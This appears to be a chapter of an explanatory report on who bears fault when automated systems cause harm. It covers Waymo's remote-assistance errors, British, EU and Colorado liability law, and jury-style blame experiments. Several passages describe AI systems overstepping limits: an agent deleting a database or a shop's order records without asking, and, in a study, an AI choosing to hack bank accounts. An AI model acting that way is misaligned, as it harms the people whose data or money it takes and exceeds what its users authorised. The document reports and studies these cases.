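At least one of the later incidents involved a person. Waymo's cars can contact staff in a distant office when the software cannot reliably interpret a situation. This is remote assistance, which the SAE defines as information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless vehicle. The worker might identify an object or suggest a route, but the car still controls its own steering and brakes. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

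In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, and braked to a stop by itself. The NTSB reported that a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

A remote driver is an operator in much the same sense as Vasquez, with a duty to watch the road and the means to stop the car. A remote assistant may see the scene only after the car sends a question, and cannot be blamed for missing a hazard before then. But an assistant can give a wrong answer, and the effect depends on what the developer has programmed the car to do with it.

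### The answer "No"

NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

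The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, more than 1,000 miles away, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has published facts from its Waymo investigation but is still working on the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, and none had appeared by early December 2026. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet nevertheless announced the findings under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), which put the agent in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

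The agent made an error, because the correct answer was yes. It is unclear whether the agent was careless, because the NTSB has not said what images the agent saw, how clear they were or how long the agent had to look at them. If the lights and stop arms were plain to see, most colleagues would have answered correctly and the agent would deserve some blame. If the image was dark or cropped, any of them might have made the same error. The wording may also have contributed, because the question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, and a "No" could have referred to either.

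The evidence so far suggests that the design was also at fault. In Tempe, the software misjudged the hazard and left a human to catch the error. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, but the human's answer set it moving again. Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer could release the car, although the two possible errors had very different consequences. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car for perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" sent it past children boarding a bus.

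Asking a second agent would have been an obvious check. If each agent gets such a question wrong one time in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in 10,000. Two agents looking at the same poor image would both be wrong more often than that. Waymo could instead have programmed the car to wait, whatever the agent answered, until the bus moved off or the software was confident that its arms were retracted. Waymo may have had a check like these that also failed, but the NTSB mentions none.

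The incident involved both a human error and a design that depended on one answer. The design problem is the more useful finding because it applies to every agent. As with Amazon's engineer, the distinction between human error and design would probably matter little to an injured outsider, since Waymo also designed and ran the car. If the agent worked for a contractor, Waymo might try to pass on some of the cost, but that would not excuse its own design. School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation had raised wider concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

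Waymo's best argument is that human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but this is a weak answer to a claim of negligence. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers, and Waymo reviewed how often human drivers do this before deciding on its recall. The comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis make roads safer overall. For negligence, however, the standard is a reasonable driver, who stops for school buses even if the average motorist on East Oltorf Street does not. The fault in Waymo's software also affected more than 3,000 cars, while a human driver's lapse affects one.

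### Who gets the ticket

Police normally give a traffic ticket to the driver. In 2017, Texas decided to treat the owner of a driverless car's automated driving system as its operator under traffic law. Waymo owns its cars, and it reported 12 citations linked to the first school bus fault. The rule works whether the cause was the software or the agent in Michigan, because the company is responsible for both.

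California was slower. Parking tickets there go to a vehicle's registered owner, so robotaxis have long received them, but police had no practical way to ticket a moving car without a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and could only report the turn to the company.

Since 1 July 2026, under Assembly Bill 1777, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine. It is meant to give the DMV a record of violations to use when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a company's permit. A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect Alphabet, so a threat to the permit could be the stronger sanction if the DMV acts on the notices it receives. Britain has gone further and made a company legally answerable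 for how an authorised self-driving car drives.

### The freeway restriction

California used its power over permits against Waymo in November 2026 over a problem that began earlier in the year, when the company's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software could let a car enter such a zone and "continue driving at speed", according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo had no remedy yet and restricted freeway driving while it developed one. It resumed freeway service later in the year.

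In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that the DMV cited repeated incursions despite the restrictions and corrective action that followed similar incidents in May.

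Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and noted that the one on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That record is good evidence against banning robotaxis altogether, but it does not excuse a fault the company had known about for months, any more than a surgeon's low death rate excuses leaving a swab in a patient. After the June recall, Waymo could hardly argue that another incursion was unforeseeable.

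Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued its service on city streets. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction, and it has set no date. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so its freeway cars again have an operator who could be blamed for looking away.

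## Laws that fix responsibility before the accident

In nearly all the cases so far, people learned how fault would be divided only after an investigation or a trial. A legislature can settle some of this in advance by specifying which company is responsible for a machine's behaviour, who pays the victim first, or how the cost is divided. Britain, the European Union and Colorado have each passed such a law, and a hypothetical crash shows how much the laws differ.

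A car is driving itself along a main road while its user sits in the driving seat watching a film on the built-in screen. The car approaches roadworks that its system cannot handle, so it stops the film, sounds a chime and tells the user to take over within ten seconds. He ignores it. The manufacturer designed the car to slow to a halt if nobody responds, but it carries on for several more seconds and hits a pedestrian who is crossing without looking. Her losses are 100,000 in the local currency. Suppose every court would assign 60% of the fault to the user, 30% to the manufacturer and 10% to the pedestrian, as in the delivery robot case.

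### Who answers for the driving in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers only vehicles that can drive safely and legally without someone watching the road, ready to step in. A car that needs its driver to watch the road, like the Tesla in *Benavides*, falls outside the scheme, and its driver remains responsible. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person with general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. The government must set that standard at least as high as the safety of careful and competent human drivers. If the car commits a traffic infraction, regulators can penalise the entity or suspend the authorisation.

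Under UK Parliament's *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself, and commits no offence through the way it drives. If the car hands back control when even a careful and competent driver could not avoid an offence, the user is still immune. Someone who got control 0.2 seconds before a collision, which was all the warning Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe, would have a strong claim to that immunity.

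The user keeps every duty that does not concern driving. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) list insurance, roadworthiness, a secure load, children's seat belts, tolls and lawful parking. The user must also hold a licence, be fit to drive, and stay awake and in the driving seat. Moving to another seat can be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car then kills someone. Using a hand-held phone remains illegal, but the user may watch the car's built-in screen because it switches off when the car needs help.

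The Act calls that request for help a transition demand, and it calls the time the user has to respond the transition period. The government must require, as far as practicable, that any legal user, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely during the period, signal when it ends, and deal safely with a user who has not responded. The Act does not set the length of the period. The Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, describes a United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems that sets a minimum of ten seconds, and asks whether Britain should set its own minimum.

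The immunity ends when the period does, so in the invented case prosecutors could consider charging the user for what the car did next. But there is an exception if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with an unresponsive user, as its authorisation requires it to. This car should have stopped and did not, so the user has a good defence even though he ignored the demand. He would have to prove that he was the user-in-charge, but he would need only enough evidence of the car's failure to raise the issue, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The exception would not help him if the car had stopped exactly as authorised and another vehicle had run into it.

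Waymo's driverless taxis have no user-in-charge, so in Britain they will need a licensed operator, a company responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator may hire contractors as remote staff but will remain legally responsible for overseeing the journey. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to mislead regulators or withhold safety-relevant information, the kind of conduct for which Cruise was penalized. Separate inspectors will investigate accidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

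### How British insurers pay first

The immunity covers only criminal liability. Compensation for the pedestrian falls under an earlier law, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable to the victim. She does not have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the car need only have been a partial cause. Her own fault still reduces her compensation, so the insurer would owe her £90,000.

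The insurer can then claim against anyone else who was liable to the pedestrian, such as the manufacturer under product liability law. By then she has been paid, and the insurer bears the cost and risk of proving that the software was defective. This is a large practical change from *Benavides*, where the victims had to prove the defect themselves.

The 2018 Act treats neglected software similarly. If the owner had skipped an update he knew was critical to safety, and this directly caused the crash, the insurer would still have to pay the pedestrian. It could then recover money from the owner as far as the policy allowed, and the policy could exclude cover for his own injuries. An insurer also owes nothing to a user whose negligence in switching on self-driving at the wrong time wholly caused the accident.

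There is a gap between the two Acts when the user ignores a demand. The 2018 Act defines a car as driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. An insurer might argue that the car no longer met this definition once the ten seconds ran out. If the argument succeeded, the pedestrian would probably still be paid, because ordinary motor insurance covers a negligent driver, but she would have to prove the negligence. The argument matters more for the user's own injuries, since an ordinary policy usually pays nothing to a driver who caused the crash.

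Such disputes will depend on the car's record of when the system was on and when it issued the demand. According to the call for evidence, the government is considering a requirement to keep this data for 39 months, which covers the three years an injured person has to sue plus three months to retrieve the data. It is also considering whether to make companies share the data with insurers.

Insurers' duty to pay first has been in force since April 2021, according to *Part 1 Automated vehicles*, but the 2024 Act's scheme is not yet operating. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) shows that the statement was still a draft in September 2026. The Department for Transport announced in 2025 that the full Act would take effect from the second half of 2027. The rules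 on permits for driverless passenger services took effect earlier, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

Marketing restrictions take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. They make it an offence to promote driver assistance in ways that could make people think they need not watch the road. Tesla's video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons would be an obvious candidate for prosecution. A British prosecutor could bring a case even if there had been no crash and no buyer had relied on the claim.

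### The manufacturer's share under EU law

The EU addresses responsibility through product liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A car sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2028.

Software now counts as a product, whether it is built into a car or runs in the cloud, although free software supplied outside any business is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this partly by the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which under the directive's preamble includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration. A manufacturer will therefore struggle to argue that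 ignoring a takeover demand is unforeseeable, since the demand exists because users will be doing something else.

The pedestrian must still prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive gives her help with evidence that sits in the manufacturer's files. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the car was defective in any of these situations:

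- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use

If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. If a car should have stopped after ten seconds but drove on, that looks very much like an obvious malfunction.

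Article 13 then determines how much she receives. When a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, the third party's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The user is a third party to the pedestrian's claim, so his 60% share does not reduce her award. Her own fault can reduce it, which would leave the manufacturer owing her €90,000. The manufacturer could then try to recover €60,000 from the user under national law, but would bear that loss itself if he had no money.

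The result changes if the user is the one claiming compensation. If he broke his arm in the same crash, he is also an injured person, and a court may reduce or refuse his compensation because he ignored the demand. The preamble gives the example of an injured person who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

The 1985 directive already contained the rule about third parties. The new directive matters more for extending the rule to software and making defects easier to prove. If an EU court had found the defect in *Benavides*, Tesla would have been liable to the victims for all of their compensation, not just a third.

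If the car was not defective, for example because it braked as designed and the pedestrian stepped out too late for any car to stop, she would have to rely on national traffic law and the user's motor insurance instead. The directive also gives claims only to people, not companies, and excludes data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database.

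Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Four days before the deadline, it was not clear which of the 27 had done so. A delay could weaken the pedestrian's claim, because one private party cannot enforce a directive directly against another. Courts in a late country would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they could not simply apply the new presumptions against the manufacturer.

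### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with the operator more directly. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, must design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If an operator was never trained or had no way to stop the system, that would be evidence that the deployer or developer had breached its duties.

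These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in May the EU's institutions agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the delay as one of several signs of concern about over-regulation.

The duties do not apply directly to the self-driving car, because the AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules. A duty of oversight would apply to the car only once lawmakers added it to those rules. The Act also does not decide who compensates a victim. But where its duties cover a product, breaching one meant to prevent the injury could trigger the directive's presumption that the product was defective.

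### Colorado's split between developer and deployer

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, divides responsibility between the company that develops a system and the company that deploys it, leaving out the operator. It covers technology that uses personal data to influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. If such a decision leads to a claim of unlawful discrimination under state law, the court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. The law does not create a new right to sue, so victims must have a claim under existing law.

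The law does not cover the pedestrian. No one made a decision about her job or her loan, and a car's failure to stop for someone is not discrimination in any of the areas the law covers. Even if she had been hit in Denver, she would have to rely on ordinary injury law, under which a Colorado defendant generally owes only its own share of the damages.

The law does cover an employer that uses a developer's tool to rank applicants, as the developer advertised, when the tool unlawfully marks down older people. If a court put 70% of the fault for a $100,000 loss on the developer and 30% on the employer, they would owe $70,000 and $30,000. The law does not make either of them liable for the other's share, although existing law still may. The law also cancels contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. This protects deployers in practice, given the usual terms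 of software contracts.

The developer would not be liable under this law if the employer used the tool for a purpose the developer had not intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, even if the developer could have predicted that use. This is close to New York's rule in *Robinson*, which protected the maker of the moulding machine no matter how foreseeable the hole in its gate was. The developer's liability is narrower than under the foreseeable misuse test in EU law. But the word "configured" limits the protection, because a developer whose own default setting allowed the use would find it hard to argue that it was unintended.

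The law also addresses complacent reviewers. A person who is denied a job or a loan can ask for human review, to the extent that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, access to the evidence and authority to change the result, and must be someone who "does not default to the system output". The last condition is hard to check, because if a reviewer agrees with the tool in 98% of cases, the reviewer may be deferring to it, or the tool may usually be right.

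This law replaced a broader one from 2024 that included a duty of reasonable care and mandatory risk management, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. A federal lawsuit had challenged the earlier law, and enforcement stopped while legislators prepared a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Polk adds that this depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then. Draft rules went out for comment in August 2026.

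### The same crash in an American court

Elsewhere in the United States, the pedestrian would also depend on ordinary comparative fault, which would entitle her to the same amounts as the bystander hit by the delivery robot. The takeover demand would be the manufacturer's best evidence against the user. The pedestrian would answer that the manufacturer had expected some users to ignore the demand, because it had designed the car to stop when they did.

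Federal law does not replace these state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, mainly covers how regulators should oversee the safety of automated vehicles and how far states may set their own requirements. It has no equivalent of Britain's responsible entity or user immunity. Under the vehicle safety statute it would amend, a company that meets a federal standard can still be liable at common law. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because the federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. Developers may be able to use the same argument if regulators write detailed standards for automated driving.

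| Law | What the pedestrian can claim | If the user cannot pay | If the car had no defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £90,000 from the insurer | £90,000 | Still the insurer |
| EU directive | €90,000 from the manufacturer | €90,000 | Nothing from the manufacturer |
| US, several liability | $60,000 from the user, $30,000 from the manufacturer | $30,000 | The user only |
| US, joint and several liability | $90,000 from either | $90,000 | The user only |
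| Colorado's 2026 law | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The court's view of who was at fault is the same in every row where the law applies. The laws differ over who must prove the defect and who bears the loss if the user cannot pay. In an American state with several liability, the injured pedestrian bears both burdens.

### Objections about careless users and costly products

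A user who will not face prosecution for how the car drives has less reason to pay attention. This is intentional in Britain, because the car must be safe without anyone watching it. Research on automation complacency supports this choice.

The objection is stronger at handover. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* warns that a disengaged user is less able to retake control safely. Someone who looks up from a film may have both hands on the wheel within ten seconds and still not understand the road ahead. If the government allows too short a handover period, it will create a moral crumple zone by law, with the user answerable for a situation the car handed over. The Act offers some protection. The car must cope with a user who does not respond, and a user who does respond is judged by what a careful driver could have done in the circumstances. But the Department for Transport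 was still asking for evidence on how safely people resume control, so nobody can yet say whether ten seconds is enough.

Insurance may also make users less careful. The British user in the invented case ignored a clear warning, yet his insurer pays the pedestrian, and he may face little more than a higher premium at renewal. Insurers could charge more to people who ignore such warnings, if they can get the data. In the EU, the manufacturer's right to recover the user's share from the user gives users some reason to be careful, though that right is worth little against someone without money.

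Developers object to the cost. Under Article 13 a manufacturer with 30% of the fault may pay three times its share, and Tesla argued in *Benavides* that heavy liability delays new safety features. But someone has to bear the loss when the user cannot pay, and a manufacturer, unlike a pedestrian, can insure against it and spread the cost over every car it sells. The manufacturer also pays only if its product was defective, and carmakers have sold cars in Europe under the same rule on third parties since the 1980s. This argument is weaker for a small software company, which may have few customers to share the cost and no insurer willing to cover an unpredictable AI agent. Under the directive, a manufacturer that uses such a company's software can agree not to seek reimbursement from it, but the company remains liable to the victim.

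Colorado's approach costs developers less but has a different weakness. A developer can reduce its liability by describing its tool's intended use narrowly, even if it expects customers to use the tool more broadly. Unless courts compare that description with the developer's advertising and default settings, developers will benefit more from wording the description carefully than from designing the tool carefully.

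## Experiments on how people divide blame between users and AI systems

In an American civil trial, what each party pays usually depends on percentages of fault that jurors assign and don't have to explain. The Miami jury that put 33% of the fault on Tesla did not say why it chose that figure. Researchers study how people arrive at such figures by giving volunteers written accounts of invented accidents and asking them to assign the blame. Nguyen and colleagues came closer than most to a juror's real task. They studied 199 American volunteers and registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

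### Blaming a party that cannot pay

Participants first learned simplified tests for negligence, covering lack of care, but-for cause and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four invented lawsuits in three phases. Each lawsuit concerned a $100,000 loss.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that developed and deployed it, and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the AI system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned the rules for converting percentages into money, then divided the fault once more while an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

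Of the 190 participants who passed a reading check on both lawsuits, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. This was much more common when the system had contributed to the harm. One participant gave 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted files and none to its maker, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but reasoned that it could only delete what its deployer's settings allowed.

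### Why the estimate runs from 27% to 73%

Three participants divided fault in a lawsuit over an unpublished novel. The author had emailed it to a friend, who uploaded it to an AI system for feedback. The system learned the text and reproduced long excerpts for strangers, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. All three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the friend and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, they disagreed about where its share should go. The last two columns apply comparative fault with several liability.

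| Participant | Author | Deployer | Friend | Author recovers if both can pay | Author recovers if the friend has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B kept the other three parties' shares in proportion, dividing each by 0.85 so that they again totaled 100%. Participant C changed the verdict and assigned the deployer less fault than before the AI was removed.

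Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI to the user or the victim. C's blame leaked on any definition, but whether B's did depends on where the AI's share should go. If a deployer should be responsible for its AI as an employer is for an employee, any of that share that reaches the user or the victim is leakage, which occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%). If the other parties should absorb the AI's share in proportion to their own, as American courts commonly arrange when one defendant cannot pay, B's blame did not leak. On this definition, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgements (27%), excluding two that had given the AI all the fault. The 27% figure is better evidence that people turned against the user or the victim, while the 73% figure estimates how often a deployer would escape some of the blame for its own system.

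Neither figure measures leakage in a real trial. Real jurors never see an AI system on the verdict form, but every participant started with the AI as an option and then lost it. Testing whether users fare worse in court because jurors cannot blame the software would have required a group that divided fault among three parties from the start.

### The deleted shop records

One of the four lawsuits resembles the PocketOS deletion, except that the user and the victim are different people. Mr V, who owns an online electronics shop, suggests sharing a server with his neighbour Mr U, who runs a restaurant. Mr V sets up and manages the account. He uses one password for both businesses and doesn't label whose files are whose. The server company emails him twice to recommend labels and its free backups, and he ignores both emails.

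Mr U later gives the password to an AI system and tells it to fix his slow website, without mentioning Mr V's data. The system finds that the server is full. It assumes that order records more than a week old are useless, because customers' complaints about food deliveries must be settled within two days, and deletes those records without asking. Most of them belong to Mr V, who loses $100,000 and sues both Mr U and the company behind the AI.

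Participants blamed the AI in 37% of their judgements of this case. With the AI removed, they assigned Mr V an average of 41% of the fault, which would cut his compensation to about $59,000. The researchers had written the story to suggest about 50%. In one group of 51 judgements, 17 assigned him between 50% and 70%, which would leave him with no compensation in a state that bars recovery by victims who bear half the fault. Participants held Mr V's missing backup heavily against him, even though nobody had told the AI to delete anything.

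The result depends partly on facts the researchers supplied. They told participants that the company could easily have made its AI ask before deleting files, that it had no duty to check who owned the data, and that Mr V had promised to look after the server. At a trial, the lawyers would have disputed at least the first two.

### When jurors see the bill

In the last phase, two-thirds of the participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as the 50% bar, and the rest learned rules without one. The researchers expected people to adjust their percentages to help the victim, but only 10 of 258 judgements crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Pooling all the rules, they estimated a shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

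Participants who crossed the 50% threshold never mentioned the money. One cut Mr V's share of the blame from 50% to 49%, which would have raised his compensation from nothing to $51,000, and repeated their earlier reasons almost word for word.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some pollution cases. If the proposed rule were applied to participant C's verdict and the friend could not pay, the author would collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. The rule would not remove the 15 percentage points that C had added to the author's own share of fault, and in 23 of the 97 judgements the blame shifted only to the victim.

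The researchers add that jurors are unlikely to invent fault just to make a rich deployer pay, but their evidence is thin. They estimated that the joint liability rule raised the chance of a finding against the deployer by 0.6 percentage points, but the confidence interval extends to 7.5. Two participants also raised the deployer's share from zero to 10% after learning the rule. Such cases would be expensive for an innocent company, since 1% of the fault is enough to make it liable for all the damages. The rule would also make deployers pay for fault that really was the user's, so it needs a better justification than leakage, such as a company's ability to insure against the loss.

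The sample was also unlike a jury. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. The participants applied only the rules of negligence, whereas a claim against a developer often rests on product liability. A juror who blames the AI in a product case can find the product defective, and so might shift less of that blame to the user, but nobody has tested this.

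### Blaming the person who takes over

Unlike Mr U, many operators have a duty to watch the AI work. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery uses the term "fumble bias" for the habit of blaming whoever receives control from a machine. In the first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read sixteen reports of crashes that happened after an AI instructed the driver to take over. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28. Two more groups of 30 rated the driver against the AI's developers, averaging 12.5, or against the company that created the AI, averaging 15.4.

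Some of this blame was fair. In certain reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so the handover may have had little to do with it. But participants also blamed the driver when the crash came moments after the handover, which is harder to defend.

Avery's second experiment makes a cleaner comparison. Its 130 participants read about a judge who had followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The defendant could not pay and stayed in jail, the charges later failed, and auditors suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert. On a blame scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average was 46.8 with a human adviser, close to equal blame, and 37.6 with an AI. Because the judge acted identically in both versions,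 the nine-point difference is good evidence that people blame a human more when the other party is a machine. The difference is much smaller than the first experiment would suggest.

Avery's explanation is that people look for someone capable of a moral choice. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, against 50 for the human expert and 63 for the judge. Nguyen and colleagues found little support for the related idea that people blame an AI more if they think AI systems can plan or feel. The correlations were about 0.1 and could easily be zero.

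In a further experiment with 80 people, Avery told half that research shows handovers set the recipient up to fail. Their average was 49.4, against 38.3 for those who read only the story. Giving jurors this information may not be a simple remedy, because the experiment presented only one side. In court, the information would come from an expert witness, and the other side would call one too.

People may not blame an operator less even when they recognise the operator's difficulty. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people about a car that suddenly prompted its driver to take over and then crashed. Depending on the version, the driver was alert, reading the news or looking for a podcast, or daydreaming. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but did not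 blame the driver any less for it. On 100-point scales, they rated the car's responsibility 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's 56 points lower.

Participants also blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to look at a screen. The substitution test would distinguish the two, because almost anyone's mind wanders during a long watch, whereas reading the news is a choice. If these participants are typical, people might have blamed Rafaela Vasquez nearly as much for the Tempe crash had she been daydreaming instead of looking at her phone.

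### Cars with two drivers, and cars with one

The stories in these experiments seldom focused on the AI's own mistake, but Awad and Levine (2020) made it explicit. They described a car that kills a pedestrian while one driver controls it and a second monitors, and they varied which of the two was human. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, human or machine. When the first driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

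*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same research, gives average ratings out of 100 from an experiment with 779 people. The ratings below combine blame with responsibility for causing the death, in stories where everyone in control failed to act.

| Who was in control | The human | The car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
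| Human driving, machine monitoring | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine driving, human monitoring | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Participants blamed a machine on its own as much as a human on their own, so they were not generally lenient towards machines. But adding a human monitor lowered the machine's blame rating by 16 points, even though the machine had made the same mistake. Uber's test car and McGee's Tesla both fit the third row, where the human received 54% of the combined ratings, far less than Avery's scale would imply. This is partly because people who rate each party on a separate scale can blame both heavily.

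Awad and Levine conclude that juries may put too little pressure on manufacturers to make supervised cars safer. However, the size of the effect varied a great deal between experiments. The human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first two experiments but only 2.6 points higher in the last and largest, with 2,000 people, and a gap that small would hardly change a manufacturer's behaviour.

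*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to contradict this. In two experiments with 198 and 317 people, participants blamed an automated driver slightly more than a human for the same mistake. Each participant judged either human or automated drivers, and the car in these stories had only one driver, so nobody else could share the blame. Participants thought a machine more likely to make the mistake, so the extra blame did not come from expecting it to drive better. The researchers suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard. Their result is the better guide to a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, while Awad and Levine's applies to a car that someone is supposed to supervise.

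### Agents that choose the harmful means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that makes money by hacking into bank accounts, and varied how much of the plan came from the user. About 160 people rated each party's blame out of 100.

| Who decided what | The user | The AI |
|---|---|---|
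| The user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The first version describes misuse, and the other two describe misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims or methods that its user did not ask for. In the second version, which is the closest to PocketOS, participants blamed the AI more than the user, the opposite of the result for supervised cars. This is most likely because a driver who fails to watch the road neglects a known duty, whereas the user in the story gave a harmless instruction and had no stated duty to supervise.

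People still judged humans more harshly for the same conduct. In another experiment, the AI asked for money and the human decided to hack the banks. The human's blame rose to 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision.

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer. In one version, the developer had found during testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In another, it had skipped the tests. In both versions, participants rated the developer's part in causing the loss at about 80 out of 100. Their ratings of the user fell, most clearly when the user had asked only for money, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Avery's participants could also have blamed developers, but those stories said that the AI had performed well in testing. People may excuse a developer mainly when they aren't told what it did wrong.

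Blame for a user who had asked only for money also fell, from 50 to 28, when the story split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. In a case like PocketOS, where one company supplied the model and another the agent, the number of parties on the verdict form could therefore affect the user's share of the blame. However, all these stories involved a deliberate crime, and people might react differently to an accidental deletion.

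### From written stories to real juries

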